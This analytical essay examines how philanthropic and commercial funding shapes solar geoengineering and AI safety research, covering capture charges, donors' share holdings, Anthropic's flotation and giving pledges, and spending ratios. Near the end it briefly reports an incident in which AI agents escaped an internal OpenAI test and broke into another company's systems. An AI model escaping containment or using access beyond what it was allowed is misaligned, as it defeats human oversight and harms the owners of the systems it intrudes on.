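1. Technology and finance fortunes pay for much of the field.
2. Those fortunes gain if governments avoid rapid cuts in emissions.
3. Research on solar geoengineering makes governments more likely to avoid them.
4. Therefore the funding serves the funders' interests.

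Critics often say little about the third premise, but their conclusion depends on it. A technology investor may dislike rapid emissions cuts and still fund research that has no effect on those cuts.

### Who pays

The premise about fortunes is largely correct for private money. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, more than half of the 33 philanthropic and investment funders came from technology fortunes, and another fifth from venture capital. Surprise and Sapinski's earlier study covered seven organisations that had each funded at least two projects. Their 91 directors had 62 links to company boards, including 24 in finance and 12 in technology. Only five were to fossil-fuel companies or carbon-heavy industries such as steel and aviation.

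Board links are weak evidence of motive because they show the directors' business connections but not why they approved a grant. The seven organisations also include the Environmental Defense Fund, whose board has many corporate ties and whose work is mostly on other subjects.

The premise is much weaker for the field as a whole. For 2008 to 2018, Surprise and Sapinski themselves report $31.3 million from European governments and about $20 million from private sources. Of the 2020 to 2025 funding for which Sanborn and Sapinski found amounts, about 60 per cent came from four public funders, led by Britain's ARIA. These published sums do not support their claim that the largest portion of funding came from the technology sector, though it may be true of the number of funders, or of the total including undisclosed grants.

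Both sides agree that the oil industry is not a major funder. SRM360 has found no evidence of fossil-fuel interests paying for work on SRM, though it warns that some funders have not shared their full records. Surprise and Sapinski conclude that the main funders do not come from fossil capital, but add that early political interest in the United States did come from think tanks and politicians with fossil-fuel backing. SRM funding is also less separate from fossil-fuel money than SRM360's finding suggests, because Quadrature Capital, whose founders created one of the two largest foundations in the field, held more than $170 million in fossil-fuel companies in 2023.

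### Do the donors gain from slower cuts?

Sanborn and Sapinski's argument about interests rests mainly on technology companies' demand for electricity. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and Sanborn and Sapinski cite an estimate that the share could reach 12 per cent by 2028. If governments restricted fossil fuels quickly, technology companies might have to grow more slowly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI would need far more energy than people had expected, and that the world might have to use geoengineering "as a stop gap". Altman is not one of the field's main funders, but he made the same connection between AI's energy use and geoengineering that the critics make.

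The report's examples also include evidence against the claim that funders want to protect their fortunes from emission cuts. Microsoft plans to reopen a nuclear plant, Meta is investing in the expansion of another, and xAI runs one data centre on gas turbines. Rapid emission cuts would threaten xAI's turbines but could make the nuclear investments more valuable. Surprise and Sapinski acknowledge that many of the funders have a record of paying for other environmental work, which makes that motive less likely. Wealthy people also own property and shares that climate change could damage, so it is unclear whether they would gain or lose overall from rapid cuts.

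Sanborn and Sapinski also do not claim to have established motives. They suggest that the funding reflects a strategy, conscious in some cases, to protect technology fortunes, but they concede in a footnote on method that their data cannot reveal funders' beliefs or intentions. They can therefore argue that the funding benefits the donors, but not that it meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent.

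### Does the research delay emission cuts?

Solar geoengineering receives too little funding to delay emissions cuts by diverting money from them. SRM360 puts the field's average funding at about $44 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while philanthropies alone gave around $15 billion for reducing emissions in 2024. Investment in clean energy was more than $2 trillion in 2025. Any delay would have to come through politics, through the moral hazard that critics have long feared.

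Surprise and Sapinski's main example is a 2020 paper by David Keith and John Deutch, a chemist and former director of the CIA. Keith and Deutch wrote it for a group of former Treasury secretaries and company executives at the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. They estimated that solar geoengineering might cost less than $20 billion a year and prevent damage worth up to 100 times as much. In their models, adding it to near-term climate policy would be worth $39–58 trillion, and estimates like these could tempt a government.

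But Keith and Deutch's best policy starts with emission cuts. Cooling then covers the period when carbon concentrations are high, and carbon removal later allows the cooling to end. Critics object that governments might take the cheap part of this plan and neglect the rest. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction that the funding data cannot test. Testing it would mean checking whether emission targets diverged between governments that took SRM seriously and similar governments that did not.

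### The campaign for non-use

Some critics' objections don't depend on the argument about donors' fortunes. In January 2022 Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and a group of other academics proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would refuse to deploy it, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. They would also oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. The campaign published Surprise and Sapinski's summary of their research on its website. Vanuatu and many African governments have also opposed the technology's use.

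The campaigners argue that no fair system of global control is possible, so powerful countries would decide the temperature for everyone. If the campaigners are right, a grant that advances the technology goes against the public interest even if the donor gains nothing. The same objection would apply to ARIA, which is not funded by a billionaire. The donors' wealth may explain why research continues, but it adds little to the argument for stopping it.

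In 2010, 193 parties to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the closest thing to an agreed public standard. They asked countries not to carry out geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis and effective international control, except for small, controlled studies. Sanborn and Sapinski think that most outdoor experiments would fall outside the exception. Supporters can reply that an adequate scientific basis requires research. By this standard, modelling and laboratory work look consistent with the public interest, while outdoor experiments are open to dispute.

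Supporters also defend the technology on humanitarian grounds. Keith and his Harvard colleague Joshua Horton argued in 2016 that it could help the world's poorest people, who suffer most from climate change. They accused the writer Naomi Klein, who wants to abandon geoengineering and pursue radical economic change, of "anti-corporate ideology". *Geoengineering for Whom?*, a critical essay that recounts the exchange, objects that Harvard's scenarios often start in the 2030s at the earliest, too late for people who need help now. That objection is weak, since many poor people will still face dangerous heat in the 2030s. The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment published the essay on its website, so funding from Open Philanthropy did not keep the Forum from publishing an attack on the research.

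If Horton and Keith are right about the benefits, wealthy donors and poor countries could both gain from the research. If both did gain, the donors would not have pulled policy away from the public interest, though the research would still require consent. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that companies' influence is not capture if the resulting policy is good for the public.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation has interests too. It is affiliated with Germany's Green party, has funded organisations critical of geoengineering, and calls for an end to the field's funding. The search behind Sanborn and Sapinski's database did not return the main groups that campaign against the technology. SRM360 leaves the foundation out of its totals because SRM is a small part of the foundation's work. So neither source shows how much money the opponents have or how concentrated it is.

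### Three charges against AI safety donors

AI safety donors face accusations that are harder to reconcile. One is that they distract from the harms of existing AI, which suits large companies. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that a focus on existential dangers could lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Rules on these subjects would affect products that companies already sell.

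RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is true of analysts, who can divide the work, but a congressional committee has limited time. Still, President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both kinds of harm.

The moat charge is that donors and AI companies promote alarm to win rules that hurt competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed the company for state laws that he said harmed start-ups. Other critics make the same accusation against donors with ties to Anthropic. Raji feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote licences that only a few companies could obtain.

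Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups building less dangerous systems would gain an advantage because they would not have to comply. He and Raji may be talking about different competitors. If complying with a licence cost $10 million, that would be 1 per cent of a $1 billion training run but half the budget of a $20 million start-up. If the law exempted small models, the start-up would pay nothing until it tried to build a large one, and Levine would be right. But a challenger planning its first $100 million model would pay an extra 10 per cent, so the rule could still protect the leaders from their nearest rivals.

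The leniency charge comes from people who fear AI more than the donors appear to. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She argues that the main donors are too close to the AI companies, prefer people who cooperate with them, and underfund groups that want a halt. Donors can reply that a halt is unachievable or that other work will reduce the danger more. They may also fear that an unpopular campaign would discredit their other grantees. These are all legitimate reasons to refuse a grant, but a donor protecting its friends could give the same ones.

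At least one case counts against the idea that donors always spare AI companies. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Two years later its sister advocacy organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Elmore could still reply that the bill regulated AI development without stopping it.

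### Which charges could be true together

All three charges can be true together as claims about effects. Donors could fund work on future catastrophes, which might lead Congress to neglect present harms. The same donors could support safety tests that large companies can afford but new competitors might struggle with, and reject campaigns for a halt, which could let the leading companies carry on building. Raji consistently makes both the distraction and moat charges.

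The critics disagree about the danger, and therefore about the public interest. Those who allege alarmism think donors exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, while Elmore thinks the risk is serious enough to justify a halt. Strict rules waste money and protect incumbents if the risk is small, but mild rules leave the public exposed if it is large. Funding records cannot show how large the risk is.

The critics also tend to assume different motives. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances whose members have different motives. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI regulation in 2023. By this reasoning, a donor can be sincere and still help pass a rule that enriches a company. In that case the company's lobbying might amount to capture, but the donor's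 grants would not.

The charges predict different things, so evidence could separate them:

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Lawmakers drop work on present harms after hearing from donors' grantees | They take up both kinds of harm |
| Moat | Leading companies support costly rules, and fewer rivals enter after they pass | Leading companies oppose the rules, or rivals keep entering |
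| Leniency | Donors reject campaigns for a halt more often than equally promising proposals | Donors back strong measures that companies oppose |

Hearing transcripts could help test the distraction charge. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings from 2023 and 2024. Researchers could use the same method to compare what senators asked before and after donor-funded experts testified. They would also need hearings without such experts as a comparison, because senators' interests changed for many reasons after ChatGPT's release.

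Evidence is mixed on the charge that regulation would give leading AI companies a moat. In 2023, Altman urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, as the head of a company seeking protection might. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Donors' grantees also backed SB 1047, which several large companies fought, and this would be hard to explain if the donors were simply serving the industry.

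### What experts on AI policy think

Wei and his colleagues offer the best evidence on how capture might work in AI policy, although they studied companies, not donors. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees worked in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and his colleagues asked what regulation should achieve, what the industry wanted, and how the industry tried to get it.

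Wei and colleagues found that most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. Their main fear was that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One said barriers to entry did not apply when a training run already cost a billion dollars. This counts somewhat against the charge that regulation serves as a moat.

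Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies could direct officials towards some problems and away from others, or persuade them to accept the industry's safety practices as the starting point for regulation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, academic capture in ten, and control of information in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned status, one of Kwak's channels. They described officials who deferred to technical experts or wanted to be close to famous executives, but no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says financial regulators did with banks.

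A former congressional staff member described how companies could support academics who already agreed with them, without paying anyone to change their mind. Philanthropic donors could do the same.

The counts show what these experts considered important, not how often each practice occurs or how well it works. Wei and his colleagues used a small convenience sample and showed interviewees a list of mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. Interviewees largely agreed that AI regulation should prevent harm, but they named 14 goals for it, so there is no single standard for deciding whether a policy has departed from the public interest.

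Their view may also be out of date. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe the companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. They too write about industry, so their work does not show that philanthropic donors have captured anything.

Wei and his colleagues propose non-industry funding as one remedy for academic capture. Philanthropic donors are an obvious source, but their critics would say this replaces one patron with another. The critics could add that Wei was a fellow at RAND, which Open Philanthropy has funded. But that does not change what the interviewees told him, and other researchers can test his conclusions by interviewing a different group.

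### From who pays to what is true

In both debates, people often judge whether a claim is true by who paid for it. A donor's interest can make a study weaker evidence for its conclusion without making the conclusion false. Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and an unbiased researcher would report it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. A report in its favour from that researcher raises the chance to 90 per cent.

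Suppose that funding pressure makes the researcher report the claim 95 per cent of the time if it is true and 50 per cent of the time if it is false. A favourable report then raises the chance that the claim is true from 50 per cent to only 66 per cent. If the researcher would report the claim whether or not it was true, the chance stays at 50 per cent. It would fall below 50 per cent only if the researcher were more likely to report the claim when it was false, and a donor's interest alone is no reason to expect that.

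The source of a claim's funding doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Aerosols could still cool the planet if technology money paid for the research, and AI could still be dangerous if Open Philanthropy paid for research on its risks. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's money doesn't refute the case against geoengineering either. Research can also be mistaken when its donor has no financial stake in the result.

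## Donors who own part of the technology

Some donors in both fields own shares whose value could depend on the work they pay for. This is a conflict of interest because the shares could sway their judgement about that work, whether or not they do. A judge who owns shares in a company has the same kind of conflict when that company appears in her court, even if she rules against it.

A conflict of interest concerns a person's position, bias concerns their judgement, and capture concerns what happens to a public or scientific body. People on both sides of these arguments mix them up. A donor who answers a charge of conflict by insisting that he is honest is denying bias instead. A critic who finds that a donor owns shares and concludes that the grants were corrupt still has to show that the donor would have decided differently without the shares.

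A donor who has invested in the technology gains when research makes it look safe or necessary, while one who has invested in a rival gains when research makes it look dangerous, and may fund its critics too readily. The same shares can create both problems. Someone who owns part of Anthropic could gain from research that makes AI in general look safe or necessary, and also from research that makes OpenAI look dangerous. A personal tie, such as a marriage, can affect a donor's judgement even without shares, and unlike shares it can't be sold.

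### A start-up investor and a fund with oil shares

MIT Technology Review names Chris Sacca and his wife, Crystal, among the wealthy people who have paid for research or policy work on solar geoengineering. His firm, Lowercarbon Capital, was also among the investors who put $60 million into Stardust Solutions, a solar geoengineering company, in October 2025. Stardust needs customers, presumably governments, so its investors gain when studies make stratospheric aerosol injection look practical and lose if research links it to drought.

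Sacca was already giving by 2021, before his firm invested, so he cannot have made those early gifts to protect its shares. He was also enthusiastic before the investment, calling reflected sunlight essential to human survival in 2023. But any grant he makes now could raise the value of his firm's investment.

Quadrature's conflict is less direct. Quadrature Capital, whose profits fund the foundation, held shares in dozens of fossil-fuel companies, including ConocoPhillips and Cheniere Energy. Such companies don't own the technology, but they could gain if governments treated cooling as a reason to cut emissions more slowly. Asked whether private foundations might steer findings to suit themselves, Greg De Temmerman said the foundation was "completely transparent in our funding" and used the money only for public benefit.

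That reply answers only part of the question, because a foundation can publish every grant while its founders profit from the results. De Temmerman's figures are a better defence. Solar geoengineering made up 5 per cent of the foundation's $930 million portfolio, and most of the rest went to cutting emissions, removing carbon dioxide and helping vulnerable communities adapt. Founders who wanted to protect about $170 million of oil and gas shares would hardly spend so much on reducing demand for oil and gas. The foundation also refuses to fund for-profit start-ups, so it has no stake like Sacca's.

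Douglas MacMartin, a geoengineering researcher at Cornell, sees no problem with private money if its sources are disclosed and donors have no direct influence on the research. Duncan McLaren, a fellow at UCLA, worries that researchers will be reluctant to produce results that a grantmaker seems not to want. That could happen even if the donor never contacts them. When a donor's shares are disclosed, readers know to be careful, but researchers may also learn which results would please the donor.

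### A seat on OpenAI's board

In AI safety, conflicts of interest began before the main donor owned any AI shares. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. But Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it published the grant.

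Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave a safety-minded donor some say over the company, which many critics of AI developers would welcome. It also gave him a duty to OpenAI while he was choosing grants for a field that needed to examine OpenAI's work. He left the board in 2021.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others. Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz also served as a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote.

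For about four years, the field's largest donor owned part of a company that the field was supposed to scrutinise. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, nearly as much as his grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, had given to AI safety in ten years.

Moskovitz told the Times that he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety". He has also posted on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, may be advancing too quickly for society to control. An investor who cared only about his shares would probably not write that, though a post is a much smaller sacrifice for him than a grant to people trying to slow the company down.

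The Washington Examiner reports a more specific charge about chip export controls. Buchanan, who came from the donor-funded CSET, worked on the controls at the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls, which could help the company by holding back Chinese competitors. Some critics call this a conflict of interest.

The conflict was mainly Moskovitz's, since he owned the shares and the Examiner reports none in Buchanan's name. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so it cannot have started the centre to help Anthropic. The shares could have affected only the grants made after Moskovitz invested. To show that they did, a critic would need evidence that CSET received more money or different instructions after that point.

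### A marriage and a small community

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and stayed at Open Philanthropy for about three years after she helped found the company. During that time he helped choose which AI research and policy work to fund, while his household could gain or lose from the results. He joined Anthropic in early 2025. If Anthropic's seven founders hold equal stakes, Amodei's was worth about $20 billion when the company went public. Her pledge to give away 80 per cent of her shares would still leave about $4 billion.

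The ties extend beyond one couple. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Dario Amodei has distanced himself from the movement but has signed its best-known pledge, to give at least 10 per cent of his income to effective charities.

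Geoengineering had a similar problem when Gates's advisers were also his grantees. Grantmakers who avoided everyone with a personal tie would lose some of their best-informed advice, but relying on those people is still a conflict of interest.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and gave its founders and many of its 5,300 employees fortunes they could donate.

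Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they hold about 1.69 billion shares in total. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the flotation price, in a report published by the Utah news site KSL. However, Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic told investors the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year.

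Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks AI donors may move faster because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate scheme, in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. It adds one share for each share a newer employee pledges, and three for each share a longer-serving employee pledges. A long-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares therefore secures $4 million for charity. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at a share price of $95, employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion.

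Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company, into the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the flotation price, at which the fund was worth about $70 billion. If the price rose by 50 per cent, to $124.50, and the board added the extra shares, the fund would own 7 per cent of the company, worth roughly $148 billion. The fund's value would more than double, so anyone who depended on it would have a greater interest in Anthropic's growth than an ordinary shareholder.

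Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not yet published details of how the fund will be governed. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company calculates that the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee scheme together dedicate about 20 per cent of its shares to the public good, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

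### What the pledge could mean for AI safety

If the founders keep their pledge by selling an equal number of shares every year for 20 years and giving away the proceeds, they would give $5.6 billion a year at the flotation price. According to Manifund's figures, donors gave AI safety about $566 million in 2025 and may give as much as $1.85 billion in 2026. The table compares those totals with the pledge at four share prices, including half the flotation price.

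| Share price | Value of the pledge | Giving per year | Multiple of 2025 AI safety giving | Multiple of 2026 AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the flotation price) | $56 billion | $2.8 billion | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $100 billion | $5.0 billion | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| $83 (flotation) | $112 billion | $5.6 billion | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| $121.04 (close on 3 December) | $164 billion | $8.2 billion | 14.4 | 4.4 |

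Between the low in Anthropic's share price and the December close, the pledge gained about $64 billion in value, more than a hundred times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. The low comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the December close from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026).

The founders are unlikely to give everything to AI safety. Dario Amodei emphasised the danger of extreme wealth concentration when he announced the pledge in January 2026. Anthropic's own recent commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. The company keeps its safety research in-house, and it gives help for workers as its example for the Public Benefit Fund.

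If the founders gave a tenth of the pledge to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year at the flotation price, about as much as all its donors gave in 2025. If the share price then halved, the field would receive $280 million a year, and organisations that had hired staff expecting the larger sum would have to find the other $280 million elsewhere. But the employees' gifts, Anthropic's matching shares and the Public Benefit Fund depend on the same share price, so they would have lost half their value too.

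The timing of a fall also matters. If the share price stayed at $83 for five years and then halved for good, the founders would give $28 billion in the first five years and $42 billion in the next 15, a total of $70 billion. They could keep giving $5.6 billion a year after the fall by selling shares twice as fast, but the shares would run out seven and a half years later. To protect their grantees, the founders could sell more shares early and hold the proceeds in other investments, but they would miss any later rise in the share price.

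### Will shareholders pay for the company's critics?

An online commenter predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) will receive little of Anthropic's new wealth. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says that Coefficient Giving already refuses to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

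The prediction depends on who counts as a critic. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reports that the company has also drafted a bill that would let the government block the release of a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A shareholder can therefore support regulation without opposing the company. Grants to people who want Anthropic to stop building its models would be a much better test of the prediction.

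At least one large shareholder in an AI company has funded critics of AI development. Jaan Tallinn, who supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first funding round. In 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. His fund has also supported MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Tallinn is only one donor, though, and he was interested in MIRI's ideas long before Anthropic existed.

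It is harder to test the weaker claim that owning shares makes donors less likely to fund critics, because investors are not a random sample. People who bought Anthropic shares, or went to work there, mostly believed that it was better for a careful company to build powerful AI than to leave it to others. They would probably reject a campaign for a halt even if they owned no shares. Elmore's evidence about Coefficient Giving has the same weakness.

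Suppose donors without AI shares accept 10 per cent of proposals from groups that want a halt and 30 per cent of other proposals of similar quality, while shareholders accept 4 per cent and 30 per cent. The gap is six percentage points wider among shareholders, but their beliefs could account for all of that difference. A better test would follow the same people over time. Many Anthropic employees will be free to sell their shares from the spring of 2027, and some will sell everything and leave. If those who left became more willing to fund the company's critics, while colleagues who kept their shares did not, the shares would be a more likely cause of their earlier reluctance than their beliefs. But many of these employees will give through donor-advised funds, whose grants outsiders cannot easily trace.

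Employee donations could also affect groups that do not campaign. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires the outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic shares but got a third of its budget from those employees could lose donations if it wrote a harsh report. The rule will work only if "financial interest" covers a reviewer's income as well as its investments.

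### Giving the shares to charity

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson told the New York Times that they wanted to avoid profiting personally, a motive KSL also reports. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, which the Washington Examiner calls Moskovitz's charity.

The transfer removed the couple's chance of private profit, but they had long planned to give away most of their fortune, so most of the profit would have gone to charity anyway. The transfer's main effect was to stop them from changing their minds. A charity that holds the shares still has more to spend when Anthropic does well, and the people who run it may also decide whether to fund Anthropic's critics.

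To see how strong that pressure could be, let V be the value of the charity's shares. Let d be the fraction of that value the charity would lose if a campaign succeeded, and p the chance that a particular grant makes the campaign succeed. The expected loss to the charity from making the grant is:

p × d × V

Suppose a $1 million grant to a campaign adds one chance in a thousand of success, and success would cut Anthropic's value by 20 per cent. A charity with $500 million in Anthropic shares would expect to lose $100,000, which adds a tenth to the cost of the grant. With $5 billion in shares, it would expect to lose $1 million, which doubles the cost. A philanthropic fund holding the founders' entire $112 billion pledge would expect to lose about $22 million. The expected loss rises with the chance of success, so these donors have the strongest financial reason to avoid funding the critics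 most likely to succeed.

A charity that wants to prevent a catastrophe should accept such a loss if the campaign reduces the danger enough, and a conscientious grantmaker might never think about the share price. But good intentions can make this conflict of interest harder to resist. Someone who would be ashamed to refuse to fund a critic in order to protect a private fortune might do it with a clear conscience if the money were meant for malaria nets.

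Selling the shares would remove this conflict. Selling was difficult while Anthropic was private, but the flotation has created a public market. At the time, the New York Times expected Moskovitz's original investment to be worth billions, which suggests that the nonprofit had kept much of it. The nonprofit may be waiting for a better price or for a restriction on sales to end.

A charity that sells its shares in Anthropic can still have reasons to keep the company's employees happy. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Transformer expects Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation to benefit from Anthropic employees' gifts. These organisations could lose future donors if they funded a campaign against Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, does not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly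 dominant role" as AI philanthropy grows, but even a modest share of the new money would be large by the field's present standards.

Anthropic's founders could give away almost all their shares and keep much of their power. Under the company's rules, they jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder has a say in those votes as long as they keep 2 per cent of their original shares. A separate trust limits the founders' control because it can appoint most of the board. Even so, a founder who gave away 98 per cent of their shares would still help run the company while choosing which of its critics to fund.

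The OpenAI Foundation has the most complete version of this conflict. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation has no owners to profit from its shares, but almost all its wealth depends on one AI company. A 1 per cent fall in the value of that stake would cost it $1.3 billion, about five times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety in 2026.

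The value of the foundation's stake may soon change daily, because OpenAI hopes to sell shares to the public next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The foundation also appoints the company's directors. If a profitable model were unsafe, the foundation would be responsible for making sure OpenAI delayed it, and the delay would leave the foundation with less to give away.

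## What changes when companies outspend donors

Commercial money comes from companies or investors who expect a return from the technology. In solar geoengineering, nearly all of it has gone to one company, and philanthropists have still given more. In AI, companies spend hundreds of times as much as AI safety donors give.

### The proportions

By the end of 2025 Stardust Solutions had raised $75 million, which is 28 per cent of all the solar geoengineering funding SRM360 has recorded. Its $60 million round that October was more than twice the average amount everyone else had put into the field each year since 2021.

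The AI figures are much larger. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of that pays for chips and data centres. In January their plans totalled about $640 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, plans another $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

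The table compares these sums with philanthropic money. It uses the middle of the four companies' range. For AI safety giving in 2026, it uses both Manifund's total and a lower one that counts only Coefficient Giving's known AI grants.

| Field and period | Commercial money | Philanthropic money | Commercial dollars per philanthropic dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, through 2025 | $75 million raised by Stardust | $102 million | 0.7 |
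| AI, 2026 | $730 billion of capital spending | $1.85 billion | 394 |
| AI, 2026, lower total for giving | $730 billion of capital spending | $1.38 billion | 529 |
| AI, 2026, one company | $93.5 billion raised by Anthropic's flotation | $1.85 billion | 50 |

At this rate the four companies spend as much in 17 to 22 hours as AI safety donors give in a year. But the companies' data centres also run online shops, search engines and other firms' software, and safety researchers use the same kinds of chips, so the $730 billion is not being spent to make AI more dangerous. Donors mostly pay for people, and a few good researchers can find a flaw in a system that cost billions to build.

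Anthropic's stock market flotation is the fairest comparison with Stardust's fundraising, because in both cases investors bought shares in a single company. Even on that comparison, the ratio of commercial money to philanthropy is about 70 times as high in AI as in geoengineering.

Investors may not tolerate such spending for long. Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. A year earlier it was plus $36.4 billion. The market value of the four big spenders fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their results. Yet even if the four halved their investment, they would still spend about 200 to 265 times as much as AI safety donors.

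The ratio means that donors cannot outbid the companies for anything both want, such as computing power or skilled engineers. It is much less informative about work that the companies don't want to buy.

### Who controls the models

Geoengineering researchers can do most of their work without a company's permission, using climate models, records of volcanic eruptions and laboratory tests of particles. AI safety researchers often need access to an advanced model, and the company that built it decides who gets access. Some developers let anyone download a model and study its internal workings, but the leading companies usually don't release their strongest models this way.

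A company's safety researchers can examine a model during training and test versions that the public will never use. Outsiders typically see only the finished product, so they may miss a problem that the company has trained the model to hide, or spend months rediscovering something its staff already know.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much safety research the companies do. Each company's investment forecast gives a single total, without listing safety separately. If the four companies used even a quarter of 1 per cent of their new capacity for safety research, that share would cost about $1.8 billion, roughly what all AI safety donors may give in 2026. Without knowing the real fraction, donors can't be sure which research the companies are neglecting, and may pay for work that a company has already done but not published.

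OpenAI's accident in July 2026 shows how much depends on the companies. OpenAI acknowledged that autonomous agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy. A government agency can demand company records that donor-funded researchers can only request.

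Companies also control what their employees publish. The former OpenAI employee who described how the company's review of papers affected which projects people chose was describing agenda influence by an employer rather than a donor. An employer that dislikes a result can stop the paper, while a donor can refuse the next grant.

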